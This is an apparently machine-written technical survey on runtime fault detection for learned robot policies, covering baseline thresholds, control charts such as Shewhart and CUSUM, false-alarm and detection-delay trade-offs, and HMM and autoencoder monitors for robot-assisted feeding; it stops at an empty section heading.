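# Detecting faults in learned policies with thresholds set from fault-free runs

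## What a fault-free baseline is and how a monitor is judged

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that turns observations such as camera images and joint angles into actions. Engineers can train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. They can also use imitation learning, which fits the network to demonstrations, often given by people steering the robot. The network's weights stay fixed once the policy is in use. A run, called a "rollout" in robotics papers, is one execution of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task or to a time limit.

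A fault-free baseline, or baseline profile, is a summary of recorded runs in which nothing went wrong. A monitor raises an alarm when a later run falls outside that summary. This approach doesn't need examples of failure, which is useful because even one policy on one simple task can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six failures of a single policy whose only job was to put a square part on a peg. The part slipped from the gripper early or late, or ended up tilted in one of three ways, or the gripper never picked it up. A detector that learns from failures would need examples of all six, and of any new kind that appears later.

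### Faults, unusual situations and failed runs

A fault is a defect in the hardware, software, sensors or surroundings that changes how the system behaves. A failure is a run that does not complete its task. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that engineers do not use these words uniformly, and adopts the definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) distinguishes a fault, which is a state of the system, from a failure, which is an event. A system with a fault may still do its job, perhaps less well.

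Faults do not always cause failures. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) corrupted the data passing between a simulator and the program training a policy in it, for example by sending an observation one step late. They then tested the finished policies in a clean simulator. Of 728 corrupted training runs whose learning curves had looked fine, 723 produced a policy that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. Because these faults occurred during training, the proportion is weak evidence about faults in a robot already at work.

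A policy can also fail without a fault. Many modern policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution and can draw a bad one. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot arm pouring coffee beans into a bowl could spill some by chance while its actions looked ordinary.

An anomaly is an unusual situation. Robotics papers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, whether or not any harm follows. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a robot to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded. On their real robot, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run under altered conditions, including successful ones, though many of those successes were slow or jittery, and Xu and colleagues wonder whether they should count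 as successes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) argues that for today's large general-purpose policies, a shift in the input is not by itself a reliable sign of coming failure.

Comparing a run with a baseline can only show that something is unusual. It takes further evidence to tell whether the unusual thing is a fault and whether that fault will make the run fail.

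### The steps every monitor shares

The designs differ a lot in detail and hardly at all in outline:

1. Record fault-free runs. Robotics groups mostly take successful runs as the stand-in, which lets in any run that succeeded in spite of a fault.
2. Choose the signals to record: rewards, actions, images, or numbers from inside the network.
3. Turn the signals at each time step into one number, the score, which is higher when behaviour looks less normal.
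4. Summarise how the score behaves over the fault-free runs, for example by its mean and spread at each time step.
5. Set a threshold, preferably from fault-free runs that played no part in building the score. These runs are the calibration set.
6. Compute the score during each new run and raise an alarm when it exceeds the threshold.

Xu and colleagues follow this procedure closely. They train a score on successful demonstrations, run the policy to collect successful calibration runs, and compute a mean and a band width for each time step, which they add to get that step's threshold. The band width comes from conformal prediction, which uses ranked calibration scores to set a threshold that bounds the false alarm rate.

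Some monitors process the scores before applying the threshold. Most of the detectors that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses for comparison sum the scores since the start of the run and test the running total. Many slightly odd steps can then trigger an alarm even if no single step would. The drawback is that, if scores are never negative, a slow but healthy run can also accumulate a high total.

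Some thresholds are set using examples of anomalies as well as fault-free data. The monitor in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) scores a camera image by its distance from the nearest image in a fault-free collection, which serves as its baseline. To set the threshold, it uses a second collection that people have labelled as normal or anomalous, and keeps the candidate with the best F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected. The threshold is therefore fitted to the anomalies in that collection, and how well it works on others is an open question.

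### What a profile can hold

When a task has rewards, they are the obvious signal to monitor. Gou and Lu flagged a training run if its final return (the sum of rewards per episode) was more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs, which differed only in their random seed. When they tested each fault-free run against the other nine, they got one false alarm in 40 runs across four tasks. Policies trained by imitation usually have no reward to record, so most robot monitors use other signals.

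A monitor can measure how smooth a robot's actions are, because robots in unfamiliar conditions often jitter. Xu and colleagues do this with SPARC, a measure borrowed from the study of human movement. A monitor can also measure how far the robot is from familiar states. A method they call PCA-kmeans compresses the features of the training observations, groups them into 64 clusters, and scores a new observation by its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

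Random network distillation uses the size of a prediction error as its score. A frozen network with random weights assigns an arbitrary output to each pair of observation and action, and a second network learns to predict that output, using only successful runs. The outputs don't need to mean anything, because the second network predicts them well on data like its training data and badly elsewhere.

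The last kind of signal comes from inside the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. They fitted a linear formula that uses the network's internal values to estimate the share of the task remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average, the expected share at step $t$ is $1 - t/\mu$, and the score is the estimate minus the expected share. For example, if $\mu$ is 100, the expected share at step 60 is 0.4. If the formula estimates 0.7, the score is 0.3 and the run is well behind schedule.

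Each choice leaves a blind spot. An arm that glides smoothly to the wrong shelf has a perfect smoothness score.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

The usual unit of account is the whole run. Bhardwaj and colleagues define the detection time as the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, and as infinite if that never happens. The false alarm rate is then the share of normal runs in which the detection time falls within the time limit. One alarm anywhere in the run is enough. The true positive rate is the share of faulty runs with at least one alarm, and balanced accuracy averages the success on the two groups:

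$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{true positive rate} + 1 - \text{false alarm rate}\big)$$

A monitor that never raises an alarm gets 0.5, and so does one that always does.

Most robotics papers count failed runs, rather than faulty ones, as positives. If a monitor correctly detects a sticking gripper in a run that still succeeds, they count the detection as a false alarm. Their figures therefore measure how well a monitor predicts failure, which may differ from how well it detects faults.

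Because one alarm is enough, the number of checks matters a great deal. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the checks are independent, and a run contains 200 of them. The chance that a perfectly normal run gets through without an alarm is $0.99^{200}$, about 13%. So about 87% of normal runs raise one. To hold the whole run to 5%, each check would have to go wrong only about once in 3,900 times. Successive scores in a real run resemble each other, which usually makes things less dire than this, but nobody can tell how much less without looking at whole runs. (Users of industrial control charts often state the same risk as an average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm, which here is 100.)

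The effect shows up in real monitors. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of setting thresholds for the same score on OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, in LIBERO-10, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. One sets a separate limit for each moment of the run, as if that moment were the only check. The other takes the largest deviation in each successful run and uses those deviations to set the width of a band covering the whole run. With separate limits, alarms in failed runs came after 15% of the run on average, compared with 45% for the whole-run band, but balanced accuracy was lower, at 0.618 compared with 0.744. *ReAP* gives the repeated checks as a possible explanation, and it seems the natural one.

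When faults are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 2% are faulty, and its monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor catches 18 of the 20 faulty runs but also flags 49 of the 980 normal ones, so nearly three in four of its 67 alarms are false. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the alarms to be true.

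Test sets tend to obscure how many alarms would be false when faults are rare. Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated their monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. With that mixture, the imaginary monitor above would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones in 1,000 runs. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925 whether 50% or 2% of runs are faulty, because the measure ignores how common faults are. Plain accuracy does depend on the fault rate, but it can favor a useless monitor when faults are rare. If 2% of runs are faulty, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 98% of runs, while the useful one is right in 94.9%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports balanced figures to avoid that sort of bias. This is sensible for comparing methods, but an operator still needs to know the base rate of faults.

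### When the alarm comes

An invented run of 15 checks illustrates the timing. A fault begins at check 9, and the run ends in failure. The scores for checks 1 to 8 are 0.6, 0.9, 2.3, 1.1, 0.8, 3.2, 1.0 and 1.2. The scores for checks 9 to 15 are 1.6, 2.4, 3.0, 3.9, 4.6, 5.4 and 5.8.

| Threshold | False alarms before the fault | First alarm after the fault begins | Detection delay | Detection time as share of run |
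|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | checks 3 and 6 | check 10 | 1 check | 0.20 |
| 2.7 | check 6 | check 11 | 2 checks | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | none | check 12 | 3 checks | 0.80 |
| 5.0 | none | check 14 | 5 checks | 0.93 |
| 6.0 | none | never | missed | none |

Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 3.5 removes both false alarms but delays detection by two checks. Raising it further to 5.0 adds another two checks of delay with no benefit in this run. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, where a stricter setting of their detector for vision-language-action models gives fewer false alarms but later detection.

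Detection time, in the last column of the table, is misleading here, though many published results report it. It is measured from the start of the run to the first alarm, whatever caused it, whereas detection delay is measured from the onset of the fault. With a threshold of 2.0, the first alarm comes at check 3, six checks before the fault begins. Because the run eventually fails, this alarm is usually counted as a true positive with a detection time of 0.20, the best in the table. But the fault begins 0.60 of the way through the run, so any detection time below 0.60 means that something else triggered the alarm.

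Failed runs typically contain long stretches of ordinary behaviour before the trouble starts. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a carrot without difficulty and fails only when it has to put it in the bowl. An alarm during the grasp would seem prompt but would be wrong. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a method called Diff-DAgger on the policy π0. It had the earliest average detection time in the comparison, 0.163, but its balanced accuracy was 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

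Measuring delay requires a marked onset. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark it from sampled video frames, and they treat the result as approximate. It marks where the failure begins, which may be well after the underlying fault. Even with an approximate onset, measuring delay changes how the detectors compare. On OpenVLA, the detector with the best balanced accuracy, 0.808, raised its alarms on average almost half a run after the marked onset. Their own monitor scored 0.770 but raised its alarms slightly before the onset on average.

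Mean detection time also needs a rule for missed failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues average only over the failures their monitor catches, while Liu and colleagues count a miss as 1, the end of the run. A monitor that catches one failure in ten, at 0.2 of the run, therefore has a mean detection time of 0.2 under the first rule and 0.92 under the second. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines accuracy and timing in one number, the timestep-wise accuracy. A failed run of length $T$ with an alarm at $t$ scores $1 - t/T$, because the monitor's verdict was right only from $t$ onwards, and a miss scores 0. The balanced version averages this with the share of successful runs that have no alarms. In the invented run, the threshold of 2.0 would still score 0.8 for its lucky early alarm, and its oversensitivity would lower the balanced score only through false alarms in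 successful runs.

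## From control charts to robot monitors, 1924 to 2018

Factory engineers faced the trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection long before anyone trained a robot policy. In 1924 Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart, a plot of process measurements with limits drawn above and below their usual level. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reviews what statisticians have since learned about setting those limits.

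### Shewhart's limits

Engineers use a control chart in two phases. In Phase I they measure the process while it runs normally, or "in control", and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the measurements. They set the limits at $\mu \pm 3\sigma$. In Phase II they plot new measurements against those limits and look for a cause whenever a point falls outside. The Phase I data correspond to the fault-free runs. A usual Phase I sample, according to Does and colleagues, is 20 to 40 groups of about five items each. With grouped items, the chart shows group averages, which vary less than single items, so for groups of $n$ items the limits narrow to $\mu \pm 3\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

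The average run length follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the plotted values are independent and normally distributed, and that the engineer knows $\mu$ and $\sigma$ exactly. The chance that a normal value falls outside the limits is

$$p = 2\,\big(1-\Phi(3)\big) = 0.0027,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The first false alarm comes at sample $n$ if the first $n-1$ values fall inside and the next one falls outside, which has probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$. The average run length is therefore

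$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-p)^{n-1}p = \frac{1}{p} = 370.4.$$

The run length between false alarms varies widely around its mean of 370 samples, with a standard deviation of 369.9. Half of all charts give a false alarm within 257 samples, and 24% give one within 100.

How long 370 samples take depends on the sampling rate. At one sample an hour, they take about 15 days, which a factory can probably tolerate. A robot monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 370 checks in under 19 seconds. Over 200 independent checks, three-sigma limits would raise at least one false alarm in 42% of normal runs, or in 24% with only an upper limit. Besides causing interruptions, false alarms this frequent may lead people to ignore the monitor altogether, as Does and colleagues warn.

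### Page's cumulative sum

Shewhart's chart detects large, sudden changes well but is poor at catching small, lasting ones. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new mean. Each sample then has a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm, so the average wait is 44 samples. The three-sigma rule tests each point separately, so even dozens of slightly high points in a row won't raise an alarm. Engineers can add further rules, such as an alarm after several consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. These shorten the wait but make false alarms much more frequent, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook.

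E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published a better solution in 1954, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM. Let $x_t$ be the measurement at time $t$, expressed as the number of standard deviations above the in-control mean. The chart keeps a running sum

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. While the process is normal, $x_t$ averages zero, so the sum loses $k$ per step on average and keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of $\delta$ standard deviations it gains $\delta - k$ per step. The maximum with zero also matters. Without it, a long stretch of low readings would push the sum far below zero, and a later fault would have to make up that deficit before it could trigger an alarm.

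Some robot monitors use plain running totals, which penalise slow but healthy runs. Subtracting $k$ at each step also fixes this problem, as long as normal scores average less than $k$.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a series of 15 simulated readings in which the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading onwards. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the first twelve readings give the following sums, rounded to two decimals:

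| Reading | $x_t$ | $x_t - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 (shift begins) | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

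The sum just misses the threshold at reading 11 and passes it at reading 12, the fifth reading with the higher mean. A Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because no reading gets near three standard deviations. The highest, 2.14, comes at reading 4, before the mean rises. A threshold low enough to catch the shift from one reading would have risked a false alarm before the shift.

One series proves little, but the average run lengths in the same chapter show the same pattern. They are for charts that watch for shifts in both directions, with a second sum for downward shifts in the case of the CUSUM:

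| Shift in mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, limits at 3σ | CUSUM, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.01 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes less than a quarter as long as the Shewhart chart to raise an alarm, and it also raises false alarms less often. Its figure of 10.38 steps is plausible, since the sum gains about 0.5 per step and has to reach 5. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so factories often run both.

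The exponentially weighted moving average, $z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$, is a compromise that gives recent readings more weight than old ones. With $\lambda = 1$ it is a Shewhart chart. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and limits that give the same average of 465 samples before a false alarm, it takes an average of 10.36 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 2.36 to detect a shift of three.

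A robot monitor restarts with every run, so a CUSUM would begin each run at zero, the furthest it can be from an alarm. Factory engineers have a similar problem when they restart a machine after a repair that may not have worked. One remedy is to start the sum at $h/2$, halfway to the alarm threshold. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.38 samples to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

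### Lorden's criterion

Gary Lorden gave the trade-off between delay and false alarms its standard mathematical form in 1971. Let $T$ be the time of the alarm and $\nu$ the first sample after the change. Among all rules that run for at least $\gamma$ samples on average when nothing changes, Lorden's criterion picks the one with the smallest worst-case delay:

$$\min_T \;\sup_{\nu \ge 1}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu+1)^+ \,\big|\, x_1,\dots,x_{\nu-1}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge \gamma.$$

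Here $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the average when the change begins at sample $\nu$, and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ is the average when there is no change. The first supremum takes the worst case over all possible onsets, and the second takes it over all possible readings before the onset. A rule therefore isn't rated better because a high reading happened to come just before the fault.

Page's chart takes longest, on average, to detect a change when earlier readings have left the sum at zero, because any positive sum is already part of the way to $h$. The worst-case delay is therefore the average run length of a chart that starts at zero with the shift already present, which is 10.38 in the table for a shift of one standard deviation. In the worked series the sum was 0.14 when the mean rose, so that example was close to the worst case.

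Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give a more general form of the CUSUM. If normal readings have density $f_0$ and faulty ones have density $f_1$, each step adds $\log\big(f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)\big)$ instead of $x_t - k$. They cite a 1986 paper by George Moustakides for the optimality of this form, and his theorem concerns Lorden's criterion. For normal readings whose mean rises from 0 to $\delta$, the logarithm works out as

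$$\log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)} = \delta x_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(x_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

This is Page's formula with $k = \delta/2$, apart from the constant factor $\delta$. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives the same rule and links it to the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding between two hypotheses as data arrive.

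The theorem assumes independent samples, a lasting change, and known densities before and after it. Fault-free runs can supply an estimate of $f_0$, but $f_1$ describes a fault that may never have happened before. In practice, the engineer picks the smallest shift worth catching and sets $k$ to half of it. With $k = 0.5$, the CUSUM still catches a shift of half a standard deviation, but takes 38 samples on average.

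### Limits estimated from too little data

All the run lengths so far assume that the engineer knows $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In practice, the engineer estimates both from Phase I data, and an error in either estimate moves the limits for as long as the chart is in use.

A standard deviation computed from 50 measurements is typically wrong by about 10%. If the estimate is 10% too low, an engineer who wants three-sigma limits gets 2.7-sigma limits, and false alarms come every 144 samples on average. If it is 10% too high, the limits are at 3.3 sigma and false alarms come every 1,034 samples on average. Two factories with equally good machines could follow the same textbook and have false alarm rates that differ by a factor of seven.

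Averaging the run lengths hides this problem. The mean of 144 and 1,034 is 589, which looks better than the intended 370, but the two charts' mean false alarm probability per sample is 0.0040, which is worse than the intended 0.0027. A few very long runs raise the average run length without reducing false alarms for users whose limits are too tight.

Charles Quesenberry measured the effect in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts* (1992). With 30 groups of five items, an amount of data that textbooks often recommended, the chance that a normal group average falls outside the estimated limits is 0.00378, or 40% above the nominal value. The reason is that the limit now has a random error of its own, which adds to the scatter of each new average around it. Yet the average run length in his simulations went up, to 403. For charts of single measurements, Quesenberry found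 the following:

| Phase I measurements | Average run length, no shift | Standard deviation of run length, no shift | Average run length, shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 | 91.2 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 | 59.8 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 | 47.2 |
| 1,000 | 388 | 409 | 45.5 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 | 44.6 |
| Exact limits | 370 | 370 | 44.0 |

With exact limits, the mean and standard deviation of the run length are nearly equal. When the limits are estimated from 50 measurements, the standard deviation is eight times the mean, which suggests many short runs and a few very long ones. Real shifts also take twice as long to detect on average. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 measurements, although his charts behaved like charts with exact limits only at about 2,000.

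Even that advice turned out to be optimistic, because Quesenberry averaged over many hypothetical users. Does and colleagues point out that each real user has only one Phase I sample. Being confident that a particular chart will perform as intended takes far more data. For charts that monitor the spread of a process instead of its mean, they cite a finding that this often takes several thousand measurements, when the usual advice had been several hundred.

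CUSUM charts are especially sensitive to errors in the estimated mean, because the error enters the sum at every step. Gandy and Kvaløy use the example of a one-sided chart with $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 2.84, which gives a false alarm every 100 samples on average if the mean is exactly right. An estimate based on 100 measurements is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. The average time between false alarms is then about 64 samples if the estimate is too low and about 162 if it is too high, according to Siegmund's approximation, which Does and colleagues describe as accurate. With 1,000 measurements, a typical error still changes the average to about 86 samples if the estimate is too low and about 116 if it is too high.

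Gandy and Kvaløy show that the obvious correction, adjusting the threshold until the run length averaged over all possible Phase I samples equals the target, makes the problem slightly worse. Samples that happen to give very long runs raise the average, so the correction lowers the threshold and more users get frequent false alarms.

They propose a guarantee for the individual user instead. The threshold should be high enough that, for 90% of the Phase I samples an engineer might have collected, false alarms come no more often than intended. They estimate it with a bootstrap, which treats the Phase I data as a stand-in for the real process:

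1. Draw many artificial samples from the Phase I data, each as large as the original, picking measurements at random with replacement.
2. Estimate the mean, and any other quantity the chart needs, from each artificial sample.
3. For each one, compare the threshold that the artificial sample suggests with the threshold that would really be right for a chart with those estimates, if the original data were the whole truth.
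4. Raise the actual threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of cases.

In their simulations, the guarantee increases detection delay only modestly. (Monitors of a policy's rewards later resampled whole episodes in a similar way.) Does and colleagues strongly recommend guarantees of this type. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length goes up.

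Most of these results also assume normally distributed data. Three-sigma limits lie far out in the tails, where a skewed process can differ greatly from a normal one and Phase I data are sparsest. Setting the limits directly from observed frequencies requires a large sample, because only about one in 740 normally distributed measurements falls above the upper limit. The bootstrap only partly solves this problem. For Shewhart charts, Gandy and Kvaløy advise against resampling raw data when the sample is small, and suggest drawing the artificial samples from a fitted distribution. Many of the methods also assume independent measurements. Successive robot readings are nearly always correlated, and Does and colleagues found little work that gives the individual user a guarantee in that case.

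### Why one fixed limit suits robot tasks badly

A control chart rests on the assumption that normal measurements have the same distribution at every sample. That is reasonable for the diameter of a bolt, but a robot's signals change a lot during a normal run. In *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation* (2016), Park, Erickson and colleagues at Georgia Tech describe a robot pushing a microwave door closed. The force rises as the tool presses on the latch, drops when the latch springs down with a loud click, and rises again because the arm keeps pushing for a fixed time. A click at the right moment means that the door has shut, but if there is no click, something may be in the way.

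An invented example shows the problem with a constant threshold in such a task. Suppose that the normal score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 while the arm moves through the air, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 while it pushes, and that each phase takes up half the run. Pooling all the data gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.1, which puts the three-sigma limit at 9.4. A collision in mid-air that raises the score to 4 would trigger no alarm, even though that score is 15 standard deviations above the mean for that phase. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch the collision, but 93% of the samples from normal pushing would become false alarms. Separate limits of 1.6 for moving through the air and 8 for pushing would catch the collision at once and cause few false alarms during normal pushing.

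The simplest way to vary the limit is to make it depend on time. According to the microwave paper, Peter Pastor and colleagues did this in 2011 with a robot that used chopsticks to flip a box. They compared each signal with its values at the same moment in successful trials, and predicted failure when at least five signals were out of range for three time steps in a row. This amounts to a separate Shewhart chart for each signal at each moment, plus a rule to suppress isolated alarms.

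Time is an imperfect index, however, because the timing of events varies between normal runs. If the latch clicks half a second late in a healthy run, a time-indexed monitor registers a missing click and then, half a second later, an unexpected noise. The Georgia Tech group therefore made the threshold depend on how far the task had progressed.

### A threshold that follows progress

Their 2016 monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a run as a sequence of unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. A run can stay in a state or move to a later one but never go back, so the current state indicates how much of the task is done. Each state also has its own correlations between signals, so the monitor can treat a click as normal if force drops at the same time and as odd if it doesn't.

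The group fitted the model to successful runs only. During a new run, the monitor repeats four steps:

1. It computes the log-likelihood of all the measurements so far, which is low when they fit the model badly.
2. It estimates the probability that the run is currently in each of the states. This list of probabilities represents progress.
3. It finds the stage of the successful runs with the most similar list, and looks up the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of their log-likelihoods at that stage.
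4. It raises an alarm if the log-likelihood is below $\hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma$.

The last step is Shewhart's lower limit with an adjustable $c$ in place of 3 and a centre and width that change as the task advances. The log-likelihood covers the whole run so far, so it accumulates evidence somewhat like a CUSUM, but it is never reset. Its spread across fault-free runs tends to grow as the task advances, which probably makes a small deviation harder to detect late in a run than early.

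The group tested the monitor on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In the pushing tests, the robot closed doors, flipped switches and pressed a toaster lever while the monitor recorded the size of the force on the tool and the loudness of the sound. These tests covered ten objects and included 307 normal runs and 93 anomalous ones. The group created the anomalies by aiming the tool at the wrong place, fixing the mechanism in place, or blocking it with things like a stapler, a towel or a finger.

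In the feeding tests, the robot brought spoonfuls of yogurt to the mouths of six able-bodied volunteers. The monitor had two more signals here, the distance and angle between spoon and mouth. Each volunteer had 20 successful feedings and 12 anomalous ones, in which the volunteer pushed the robot's arm, yelled "stop" or moved their head, or the experimenters added an error of 3 to 8 cm to the robot's estimate of the mouth's position.

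The group varied $c$ and plotted the share of anomalies detected against the false alarm rate, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the pushing tasks, the varying threshold detected more anomalies than a constant one at every false alarm rate. It also beat a rule that raised an alarm when the log-likelihood dropped sharply. The feeding results were similar, but the paper shows only curves and doesn't give a number for the gain. Combining signals also helped. Force alone worked fairly well for pushing but poorly for feeding, possibly because it fluctuates while the spoon is in someone's mouth.

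These results are for a monitor with a very narrow baseline. The group trained a separate model for each object and each volunteer, and tested it on the same object or volunteer. Only the monitor was learned, not the robot's policy. In the pushing tasks, the robot's arm followed a predefined straight line. According to the paper, such stereotyped movements vary less than more general methods do, which makes anomalies easier to detect. A policy that can approach the same door in several ways would have a wider normal range at each stage, and the 2016 results can't show how much detection would suffer.

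*A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that detected 12 common anomalies with 83% accuracy in tests with eight able-bodied volunteers. The researchers then tested it at the home of Henry Evans, who has severe quadriplegia and used the robot to feed himself. Detection accuracy there was 86%, but the monitor identified the cause of an anomaly correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 81% for the volunteers. The home results are only tentative because they come from one user, but they suggest that detecting an anomaly carries over to new conditions more easily than identifying its cause.

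### A threshold that follows the state of a network

The hidden Markov models used at most four signals, which the group had designed by hand. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) wanted to use raw sensor readings instead. Their paper, *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, came out as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2018. The monitor reads 17 signals 20 times a second: one for sound, three for force, seven for the arm's joint torques, three for the spoon's position and three for the mouth's position.

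An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If it trains only on normal runs, it tends to reconstruct normal signals well and unfamiliar ones badly. The variational kind gives an expected value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each signal, not just a single reconstruction. This one also contains long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information forward from earlier time steps. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the current readings:

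$$s_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i^2 + \log 2\pi\right].$$

The first term takes each signal's squared distance from its expected value in standard deviations, the same quantity that a Shewhart chart tests, and sums it over all 17 signals.

Some stages of a normal feeding are harder to reconstruct than others, so the threshold has to vary here too. The network compresses each moment into three numbers, $z_t$, which serve as the state of the task. A second model, fitted to normal runs that were not used to train the network, predicts the normal score from the state. The threshold is $\hat f(z_t) + c$, the predicted score plus a constant margin.

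In one respect this is a step back from the 2016 design, which widened its margin at stages where normal runs differed more. The constant $c$ gives the same margin everywhere. The state also comes from the readings that the monitor is checking, so a strange enough reading could move $z_t$ to a region where the second model had no training data and might predict too high or too low a score. In the spoon collision that the paper illustrates, the predicted score stayed below the actual one, as it should.

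The full data set has 1,555 feedings with 24 people, but most were used only for training. The tests used 352 feedings, 160 of them anomalous, with eight people eating yogurt. Each test trained the monitor on seven people and applied it to the eighth, which made it harder and more useful than the 2016 test. There were 12 kinds of anomaly. Three were labeled system faults (the robot froze, missed the mouth or hit the person), and many of the others were things the person did, such as eating aggressively or knocking the spoon.

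The paper compares methods by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the monitor scores a random anomalous run as more abnormal than a random normal one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Four hand-designed signals | 17 raw signals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| One-class support vector machine (a boundary around normal data) | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Hidden Markov model with varying threshold | 0.812 | failed to train |
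| Autoencoder without memory | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| LSTM variational autoencoder | 0.856 | 0.871 |

The new monitor scored highest with either set of signals. The benefit of the raw signals is less certain. The gain from 0.856 to 0.871 is small, and the versions with 17 signals also had the extra training feedings, so the two effects can't be separated from the table. Two of the other methods did slightly worse with the raw signals. Park and colleagues also ran their network with a constant threshold. The varying threshold detected more anomalies at the same false alarm rate, but they again show this only as a curve.

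An area under the curve of 0.871 does not show how to set $c$ on a feeding robot. The false alarm rate for Shewhart's multiplier of 3 could be calculated, at least for normally distributed data, whereas the Georgia Tech group tried many values of $c$ and drew the curve. An operator would have to choose a value using a limited number of normal runs. With 20 runs, as each volunteer had in 2016, a single false alarm is a rate of 5%, and a monitor whose true rate is 10% has about a 12% chance of raising none. Conformal bands later provided a rule for setting a robot monitor's threshold from a target false alarm rate.

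## Testing whether a policy's rewards have dropped, 2020 to 2021

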